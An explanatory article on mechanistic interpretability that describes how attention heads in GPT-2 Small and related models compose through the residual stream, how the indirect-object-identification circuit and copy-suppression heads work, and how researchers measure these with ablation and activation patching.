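# How attention heads in transformers suppress competing context, bind variables and carry function vectors

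## How attention heads pass information from one layer to the next

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model converts each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

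Those 144 heads acquire their functions through training, which adjusts the weights to improve predictions, rather than by design. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, work out afterwards what the heads do. They have found heads that suppress competing words, heads that tie an attribute to the right entity, and heads that carry a compact signal of the task shown in a prompt. Such heads depend on what components in earlier layers have computed, so understanding them starts with how one layer's output reaches another.

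### The residual stream

At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding (in GPT-2, a vector for the token plus a vector for its position). Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer in a form that comes to this:

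`h_new = h_old + Attention(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attention(h_old))`

By the formula, the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. An "unembedding" matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the stream after the last layer is the token's logit.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Because components add to the stream, a component in layer 10 can use what a component in layer 2 wrote, with no help from the layers between. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream and never interact.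 What a head has written stays there unless a later component removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this by reading a direction in the stream and writing its negative, so a signal present in the middle of a model may not survive to the end.

The formula omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters a component. For any fixed input, this rescaling is close to multiplication by a constant, so most analyses omit it too, but it complicates some of the measurements below.

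### Inside one attention head

At each position a head multiplies the residual stream x by three learned matrices, and so obtains a query, a key and a value:

`q_i = W_Q x_i     k_j = W_K x_j     v_j = W_V x_j`

The query at the current position i and the key at position j give a score. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

`A(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q_i · k_j / √d )`

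Here d is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys, and j runs over the current position and every position before it. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its attention weight, and a fourth matrix converts the total back to the size of the residual stream:

`output_i = W_O ( Σ_j A(i, j) v_j )`

The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer adds all their outputs to the stream.

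Substituting the definitions into each other shows that the four matrices act in pairs. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through their product, and once the attention weights are fixed, what the head writes depends on W_V and W_O only through theirs. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends, and the second the OV circuit, which determines what it writes from there. If one saves every attention pattern from a run of a model that has only attention layers, then reruns the model with those patterns frozen, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens.

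The separation between the QK and OV circuits also produces a characteristic kind of mistake. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit makes the tokens "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit, applied to "keep", raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit has no access to the attending token, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type in their one-layer models.

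Most heads in those models did something simpler, called copying, in which the OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree, according to a test on their weights. Elhage and colleagues caution that a matrix can pass this test and still lower the logit of some tokens it should copy.

### Composition

Heads in the first layer can work only from the tokens themselves, while heads in the second layer read a stream to which the first layer has already added. If the stream at position j is x_j + e_j, where e_j is an earlier head's output, then a later head's key there is W_K x_j + W_K e_j. The second term is key composition, through which the earlier head changes what the later head can match on at position j. In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the query at the attending position and so redirects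 the later head, for instance away from a competing token. In value composition, the earlier head's output changes what the later head passes on.

Two heads joined through value composition act as one larger head, whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two heads that each attend one token back would together move information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues called these combinations virtual attention heads. They found that virtual heads had a small effect in a two-layer, attention-only model, but suspected that they matter more in larger models. Heads joined through query or key composition cannot be reduced to a single head in this way, because the earlier head changes the later head's attention pattern, which can then depend on more context than any single pair of tokens contains.

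Elhage and colleagues measured how much two heads compose by multiplying the relevant weight matrices of the earlier and later heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. A relatively large product means that the later head reads from the part of the residual stream where the earlier head writes. Their first diagram showed key composition with a single first-layer head and almost nothing else. They later found a bug in the code behind it, and the corrected diagram shows more composition, including two second-layer heads that also draw on a head attending to the last several tokens. Because the measure uses only weights, it can show that a channel exists between two heads but not whether the model uses it on a given prompt.

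### The induction circuit

The best-understood case of composition is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. In the sequence A B C A, for example, it promotes B as the next token.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. At position 2, where the token is B, the residual stream now also contains a record that the preceding token was A. Position 3 holds a record of B, and position 4 a record of C.
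2. In the second layer, the induction head builds its query at position 4 from the current token, A. It builds its keys from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 2 therefore carries A, the query matches it, and the head attends to position 2.
3. The OV circuit copies. It takes the token actually at position 2, which is B, and raises the logit of B.

The head uses only token A for matching and only token B for copying. Without the first step, a head that matched the current token against earlier tokens would attend to the first A and promote A. Key composition shifts the match one position later, to B.

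The procedure doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it should also work on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though the ordinary statistics of language couldn't help. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) turned this test into a definition. On repeated random sequences, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

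Induction heads are defined by their behaviour, and the wiring that produces it can vary. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second route that uses query composition. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and brings back that copy's position; the induction head shifts the position forward by one and attends there. Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads drive in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in prediction as the context grows longer. For small attention-only models, they had causal evidence from removing heads. For large models, they rated their evidence as medium and mainly correlational, based partly on these heads appearing abruptly in training just as in-context learning improves.

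### Measuring what a head does

An attention weight measures how large a share of position j's value goes into a head's output at position i, but it does not prove that the model uses that value. When an induction head finds no match, it attends to the first token of the text, where the value is small, so the head can contribute almost nothing even with a weight near 1. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues also plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector. The larger problem is that neither measure shows how later heads use the output. For example, the pattern of a previous-token head shows only that it attends one token back, not that the induction head depends on it entirely. Singh (2026) likewise concludes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention mechanisms, that visible attention weights are not a causal explanation.

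The other tools are easier to compare on one invented example, a two-layer model running on A B C A. At the last position, the induction head gives B an attention score of 3.3 and the other three positions a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.90 for B and about 0.033 for each of the others. The OV circuit adds 6 times the attention weight to the logit of the attended token, so B gains 5.4 and C gains 0.2. The token embedding adds 1.0 to B's logit and 1.7 to C's, perhaps because C often follows A in ordinary text. The previous-token head adds nothing directly to either logit, so the totals are 6.4 for B and 1.9 for C.

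**Logit difference** is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen rival, here 6.4 − 1.9 = 4.5. Under softmax, a difference of 4.5 means the model gives B about 90 times the probability of C. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends this measure because a component that raises both answers equally does not change it, but the measure ignores every other token. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a store and one gives a drink to the other. If the sentence ends with "John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference between the two names was 3.56 and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability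 was only 49%.

The choice of measure can change a conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that, in a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, the last token of the sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. Measuring probability can also miss components that push against the right answer.

**Direct logit attribution** splits the logit difference into shares. Since the final stream is a sum, we can find each head's share by taking the dot product of its output with each of the two answers' unembedding vectors and subtracting one result from the other. In the invented model, the induction head's share is 5.4 − 0.2 = 5.2, the embedding's is −0.7, and the previous-token head's is 0. The arithmetic is exact here only because the example has no layer normalisation. Wang and colleagues computed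 such dot products in GPT-2 Small and noted that the final normalisation left them wrongly scaled, though the approximate corrections they tried gave similar results. A more serious limit is that direct logit attribution counts only what goes straight from a head to the output, so the previous-token head's share of 0 leaves out any effect it has through later heads.

**Ablation** shows that the previous-token head is necessary, even though it has no direct share of the logit difference. Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros and runs the rest of the model. Ablating the previous-token head removes A from the induction head's keys. All four scores are then 0, so each position receives a weight of 0.25. B and C gain 1.5 each, and the logit difference falls from 4.5 to −0.7.

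Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero. They point out that later components may rely on the average output of an earlier one as a constant. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for interpreting models that score text, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction because it puts the network in a state that no real input produces. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts, which removes what varies across those texts and keeps what is constant. The choice of texts matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues wanted to remove the information that one name occurs twice, which is true of all their original sentences. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved it, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

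Either kind of ablation can also understate a head's importance, since other components sometimes compensate for the loss.

**Activation patching**, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with the one the model produced on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation copied in, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" to "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so any change the patch causes relates to which landmark is named. Ablation would mix the effects of the language, the topic and the landmark.

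The copying can go in two directions. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one and asks what breaks, which is a test of necessity. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run and asks what recovers, which is a test of sufficiency. **Path patching** narrows the intervention further, so that the copied activation reaches only one chosen later component while everything else receives the original. In the invented model, patching the previous-token head's output gives these results:

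| Prompt the model runs on | Prompt that supplies the patch | Where the patch reaches | Weight on B | Logit difference, B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C A | no patch | | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| A B C A | D B C A | all later components | 0.25 | −0.7 |
| D B C A | A B C A | all later components | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| A B C A | A C B A | all later components | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| A B C A | D B C A | the logits only | 0.90 | 4.5 |
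| A B C A | D B C A | the induction head's keys only | 0.25 | −0.7 |

The prompt D B C A has no earlier A, so its record at position 2 is of D, and copying that record into the clean run removes the match. Copying the position 2 record from A C B A changes nothing, even though that prompt reverses the right answer, because position 2 follows an A in both prompts and the record there is identical. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so a null result may reflect the choice of prompts.

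Noising and denoising can also identify different parts of a circuit. Suppose the corrupted prompt were D B C E, with both As gone. Restoring the previous-token head's clean output would achieve nothing, because the final token is E and no query matches the restored key. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such a case to an AND gate, where both parts must be intact. Noising either part breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. When two heads do the same work, the circuit resembles an OR gate. Denoising then identifies each head, but noising only one has no effect because the other suffices.

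The last two rows of the table show the type of composition. The previous-token head affects the output through what it adds to the induction head's keys, and its direct path to the logits has no effect. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to distinguish direct from mediated effects in GPT-2 Small. Their "direct" paths exclude other attention heads but can pass through MLPs, so a direct effect can include some MLP processing. The method also takes a lot of compute because there are far more possible paths than components.

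Researchers repeat such tests to assemble a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Ideally, a circuit is small, necessary for the behaviour, and sufficient to reproduce it when everything outside the circuit runs on corrupted activations. Barez and colleagues report that circuits rarely meet all three conditions, and that a typical one explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. That figure holds only for the kind of prompt the researchers tested.

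## How one head steers a later head away from a repeated name

An earlier head can change what a later head attends to by altering its query, which is called query composition. The best-known case comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model should complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Wang and colleagues published a head-by-head account of how GPT-2 Small does this, and much of the later work on the task builds on that account or disputes parts of it.

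They generated their sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Either name can come first, so a model cannot succeed by always choosing the earlier one. GPT-2 Small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, though some other word may be more probable than both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the model's errors, reported an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because it also counted such words as errors.

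### The circuit, stage by stage

One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that attention heads in GPT-2 Small carry out roughly these steps. In the table below, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0.

| Type of head | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
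| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where "John" occurred before |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | a record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where "John" occurred before |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a change in the name movers' queries |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |

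The model detects the repetition at the second "John" in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "went", the token after it, where a previous-token head has left a record of "John". In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that the name is a repeat and as a pointer to where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce that pointer.

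The S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, "John") carry the information from the second "John" to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. There it enters the queries of the name-mover heads. A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, and the inhibition signal in its query makes it attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backward from the logits. For each sentence, they made a counterpart with three unrelated names and no repeats, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They then used path patching on one head at a time, replacing its output along a single route with its output on the counterpart.

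Only a few heads in the last layers had much direct effect on the logits. Patching the direct path from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, had been pushing the logits away from the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues later explained what these "negative name movers" do in *Copy Suppression* (2023). To check that the three helpful heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at a name through each head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

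If name movers copy whatever they attend to, the choice between "Mary" and "John" must depend on where they attend. The query at the final "to" must direct that attention, because attention in GPT-2 runs only backwards and the keys at "Mary" and the first "John" cannot reflect that "John" appears again later. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Removing the four from the isolated circuit cut its logit difference from about 3.1 to 0.24.

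The S-inhibition heads give about half their attention to the second "John" and do not attend directly to the first, yet their output depends on the first one's position. They must therefore get that information from what earlier heads have written at the second "John". Path patching into their values identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching into their keys identified three more heads with less distinct attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which may amplify the same signal.

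### "Avoid that place" and "avoid John"

The inhibition signal could reduce the name movers' attention to "John" wherever it occurs (a token signal), or to a particular position in the sentence, whatever name is there (a position signal). The two would have the same effect in an ordinary IOI sentence, so Wang and colleagues built sentences in which their effects would differ.

Suppose the model is running on the original sentence, in which "John" is the second name and the repeated one. Take the S-inhibition heads' outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and copy them in. The donor sentence also repeats "John", so the token signal is unchanged, but its position signal now points to the first name, which in the original sentence is "Mary". A donor with unrelated names in the same arrangement keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant.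 With six combinations of this sort, they measured these logit differences (positive values favour the right name):

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("avoid John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted ("avoid Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John". Inverting the token signal alone halves the logit difference but leaves "Mary" ahead. Wang and colleagues fitted the six values with a sum:

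`logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token`

Here position is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one. Token takes the same values, or 0 for an unrelated name. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference, so the two effects are roughly additive. Position has more than twice the effect of the name itself.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with an altered position signal caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place caused less than 8%. The token signal presumably comes from the second "John" itself, to which the S-inhibition heads attend. The position signal seems to depend on the distance between the two "Johns" rather than their place in the text, since patching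 in outputs from sentences with a longer opening barely changed the logit difference (3.57, against 3.56 before). Wang and colleagues considered the exact form of both signals an open question.

A model that relies on detecting duplicates should make more errors when both names are repeated. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause made GPT-2 Small prefer the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the added length does not explain the errors. This fits the proposed mechanism, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have devised this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their analysis does not cover.

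### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The full circuit has 26 heads: the 16 in the table, the two negative name movers, and eight backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. Most heads matter at only one or two positions in the sentence, and the circuit makes up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model on the same measure. A circuit can also be faithful while leaving out half the mechanism if the model has two parallel routes to the answer and either is enough.

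Wang and colleagues therefore set a second test, completeness. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit, and K for any set of heads within the circuit. Removing K should hurt the circuit and the model equally:

`| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |  should be small for every K`

There are far too many sets of heads to test them all. Random sets passed, as did whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the gap found sets for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, so it is hard to tell from them what the circuit lacks. The account also leaves the MLPs in place without explaining them, yet knocking out every MLP after the first layer turned the logit difference negative, to −1.1.

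In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) criticised the 87% figure. They pointed out that Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, and so did replacing activations with those from a single three-name sentence instead of an average.

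The scores also vary widely around the average. For some kinds of prompt, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and the circuit did consistently better when the repeated name came first. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, not that one form is right and the others wrong. Averaging over sentences full of names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the 87% applies to choosing between two names and not to the earlier step of deciding that a name is due. Their criticism matters less for the path-patching evidence for inhibition through the query, because that evidence doesn't depend on the circuit being complete.

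### From heads to single directions

Path patching shows that head 8.6 affects head 9.9 through 9.9's query, but it doesn't show what information 8.6 passes on. A head in GPT-2 Small can write to up to 64 dimensions of the 768-dimensional residual stream, but distinguishing "avoid the first name" from "avoid the second" should need only one.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for such a direction in the residual stream after layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They calculated which direction would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Then they ran pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and patched the stream only along that direction. On average this removed 111.5% of the logit difference (anything above 100% puts the wrong name ahead), and the model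 predicted the wrong name in 45.1% of cases. Patching along a direction they found by optimising the model's output directly removed 140.7% of the difference and produced the wrong name in 74.8% of cases.

But their main purpose was to warn against trusting such patches. For example, a tiny network might turn an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and output twice the second value plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third value, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always 0. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch it from x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first and second values equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. That is the output x = 5 would give, even though the patch never changed the third value. The patch used the difference in the disconnected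 first value to activate the dormant second one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Patching one optimised direction in the layer 8 MLP cut the logit difference by 46.7%, even though that MLP adds almost nothing to the IOI circuit. Patching the MLP's entire activation had a small opposite effect (−8%). When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the effect shrank to 13.5%. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to this illusion.

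Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, avoided optimising on the output and read the directions off the weights. They began with the composition measure that Elhage and colleagues had applied to the weights of small models. In GPT-2 Small it was mostly noise, and pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. So they first split each matrix with singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

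`W = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ`

Each part has rank 1, so it responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output, with a strength set by s_i. The OV matrix of a GPT-2 Small head has 64 such parts, and Merullo and colleagues scored each one separately against the QK matrix of name mover 9.9. In head 8.6, one part scored five standard deviations above the head's average, and each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant part. They call this a low-rank communication channel. Two parts of duplicate-token head 3.0 connect to the S-inhibition heads in a similar way. But the method showed no such channel between a previous-token head and an induction head, so heads do not always communicate through one or two dimensions.

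### Editing the channel

To check that the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues measured inhibition as the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". This value is normally about 0.7. Deleting the dominant part of a single S-inhibition head usually lowered it by 7–14%, though deleting it from head 7.3 made little difference. When they kept only the best-connected part of each head and deleted the other 63, the value was 0.3. When they instead kept the strongest part, the one with the largest s_i, it was 0.04. One dimension per head is therefore enough to preserve nearly half of the inhibition, but it isn't the dimension in which the head writes most strongly.

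They also set the signal by hand, replacing the whole output of head 8.10 with a vector along its channel, multiplied by a number they chose. Changing the number in one direction turned the name mover away from the first name, and changing it in the other turned it away from the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The same kind of edit worked on other S-inhibition heads, but not on randomly chosen heads or on parts outside the channels. Since the vector comes from the weights, it contains no information about the sentence, so it isolates the position signal of Wang and colleagues from any particular name.

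Changing attention did not always change the model's answer. Patching the channels between matched sentences removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average but made the model predict the wrong name in only 35% of cases. That is somewhat below what Makelov and colleagues achieved with a direction in the full residual stream, which collects the output of every earlier layer.

### Why longer lists go wrong

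In ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists, where they attend from a comma back to items already named. Merullo and colleagues built a task around this behavior, in which the model mustname the one item on a list that hasn't been mentioned again. A prompt might list a pencil, a cup and a leash to buy, then describe buying the leash and then the cup, so the next item should be the pencil. With three objects, GPT-2 Small is right 64% of the time. Accuracy falls as the list grows, and the model tends to predict the last item whether or not it is correct.

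With two names, a single number can encode which one to avoid. With more objects, adjusting one channel could move the name mover's attention to the first or last item but could not single out any item in between. Merullo and colleagues then varied the channels of three S-inhibition heads together across a three-dimensional grid of settings and recording which item the name mover attended to most at each setting. The grid divided into wedge-shaped regions, one for each position in the list. These regions narrowed with each added item and began to break up at around nine or ten items.

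Setting the three channels to the region for the correct item raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. The researchers used the known answer to choose the region, so a model could not apply this repair to itself. The result does show that the name mover can pick out the right item when it receives the right signal, so part of the fault lies in the earlier heads that produce the signal. The crowded wedges would explain why even a good signal stops helping on long lists. Larger models, of up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as lists grew, though more slowly. Merullo and colleagues did not examine the channels in those models, so it is unknown whether the same limit holds them back.

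### Beyond GPT-2 Small

In a first look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that few heads affect the output directly there also, but not all of those heads attend to the two names. Merullo and colleagues had a clearer result in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size to GPT-2 Small from a different family. Using path patching, they found one inhibition head, 6.6, acting on a mover head, 9.5, and again a single rank-1 part of the inhibition head dominated the signal. Their weight-based score for query composition does not carry over cleanly to models that encode relative position inside the attention calculation, as many newer ones do. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) proposes other methods for finding the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a given token.

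*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) is the broadest replication of the behaviour, covering IOI in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. All three models prefer the repeated name early in training but strongly prefer the right one by the end. These models, too, depend on what they compute at the repeated name. In the fully trained 160M model, replacing the residual stream at the second "John" with random noise of the same norm, in layers 3 to 5, lowered the logit difference from 3.79 to −0.34. The route from the repeated name to the output may differ from GPT-2 Small's, because the suppressing head they identified in the trained 160M model lowers the repeated name's logit at least partly by writing against it directly, rather than only through another head's query. Dahiya and Blondin saw related changes over training in two GPT-2 runs and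 in OLMo, another open model, but did not assume that all these models share one circuit.

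## Copy suppression: lowering the score of a word already in the context

The S-inhibition heads change where a copying head attends. Other heads in GPT-2 Small act on the output directly, lowering the logit of a word that earlier layers already predict. Two of them, 10.7 and 11.10, are the negative name movers of the name-completion circuit, where they lower the logit of the correct name. It was unclear why training would produce such heads until McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 (also written L10H7) on ordinary web text instead of a single task. They found that its main role is to suppress copying, which hurts when the copied word is right but improves the model's predictions on average.

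### From "love" to "war"

Take the unfinished sentence "All's fair in love and". Copy suppression has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that is already in the context. Here they favour "love".
2. At the final "and", head 10.7 matches this prediction against the earlier tokens and attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

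The head needs no information about "war". In this invented example, the model chooses among only three words:

| Next word | Logit before head 10.7 | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 8.0 | 60% | 6.0 | 17% |
| war | 7.5 | 37% | 7.5 | 77% |
| peace | 5.0 | 3% | 5.0 | 6% |

The head subtracts 2 from the logit of "love" and leaves the logit of "war" unchanged, but the probability of "war" rises because the probabilities must sum to 1. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true next token. Here the true word is "war", so the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.27. If it had been "love", the loss would have risen from 0.50 to 1.77. The name-completion task is like this second case because "Mary" is in the context, earlier heads predict it, and it is correct. The negative heads still suppress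 it, but not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

Suppression helps in many cases in web text. In a sentence about Adobe users who picked "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", for example, the model tends to predict another "Adobe" right after the second one. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions that head 10.7 affected most, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit. They read the model's intermediate predictions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. In 80% of the sample, the same context token was among the ten most likely predictions before the head, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

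Over all completions, the head makes the prediction worse almost as often as it improves it. This isn't unusual, since most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions.

### The evidence in the weights

If head 10.7 suppresses copying in general, its weights should show this for nearly every token, with no need to run the model on text. McDougall and colleagues computed two matrices, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

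`OV matrix = W_U · W_OV · MLP_0(W_E)`

`QK matrix = W_U · W_QK · MLP_0(W_E)`

W_E holds the token embeddings, W_U holds the unembedding vectors, and W_OV and W_QK are the weights of the head's OV and QK circuits. MLP_0 is the MLP in the first layer. The formulas include it because GPT-2 Small relies more on that MLP's output than on the raw embedding to identify a token. Deleting the raw embedding from the residual stream after the first layer lowered the model's average loss from 3.047 to 3.044.

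Each column of the OV matrix gives the logits that the head adds to every token in the vocabulary when it attends to one token. The diagonal entry is the head's effect on that same token, and in a copying head it would be large and positive. In head 10.7, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. On real text, when the head placed more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

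Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "their". Attending to a word can also suppress its other forms, so attending to "prisons" can lower the score of "prison" the most. In 42% of the cases from real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not at the top. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the attended token, such as a plural, a capitalised form or a word with the same root.

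The QK matrix shows what makes the head attend. Each row uses one token's unembedding vector as the query, as though the residual stream at the current position held only a prediction of that token. The columns are the tokens the head might attend to. In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry is the largest, so a prediction of "love" matches an earlier "love" better than any other token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might only be attending to copies of the current token. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the predicted token in the query with the model's representation of an input token. The match became much weaker, so the head responds mainly to what the model predicts.

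Both matrices are based on the assumption that each position carries information about a single token, which is rarely true in a running model. When the researchers kept only the part of the head's keys that identifies the token, the head's attention to the most important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Reducing the query to the predicted token's unembedding vector also lowered attention in many cases.

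### How much of the head this explains

To put a number on the explanation, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything head 10.7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived. Their copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) filters the vectors that the head adds up from the tokens it attends to, in two ways:

- The QK part keeps the vectors from the 5% of context tokens that the stream predicts most strongly, and replaces the rest with averages.
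- The OV part reduces each vector to its component along the unembedding vector of the token it came from, and keeps that component only if it is negative.

For "All's fair in love and", what remains is the head's push against "love". The researchers compared the model's normal predictions π with its predictions π′ after an ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

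`D(π ‖ π′) = Σ_t π(t) log( π(t) / π′(t) )`

`effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA`

D_CSPA is the average divergence under the preserving ablation, and D_MA is the average divergence when mean ablation removes the head's whole direct effect on the output. The result was 76.9% for the full preserving ablation, 81.1% with the OV part alone, and 95.2% with the QK part alone. On the 1% of completions where the head matters most, the full ablation preserved 88.1%.

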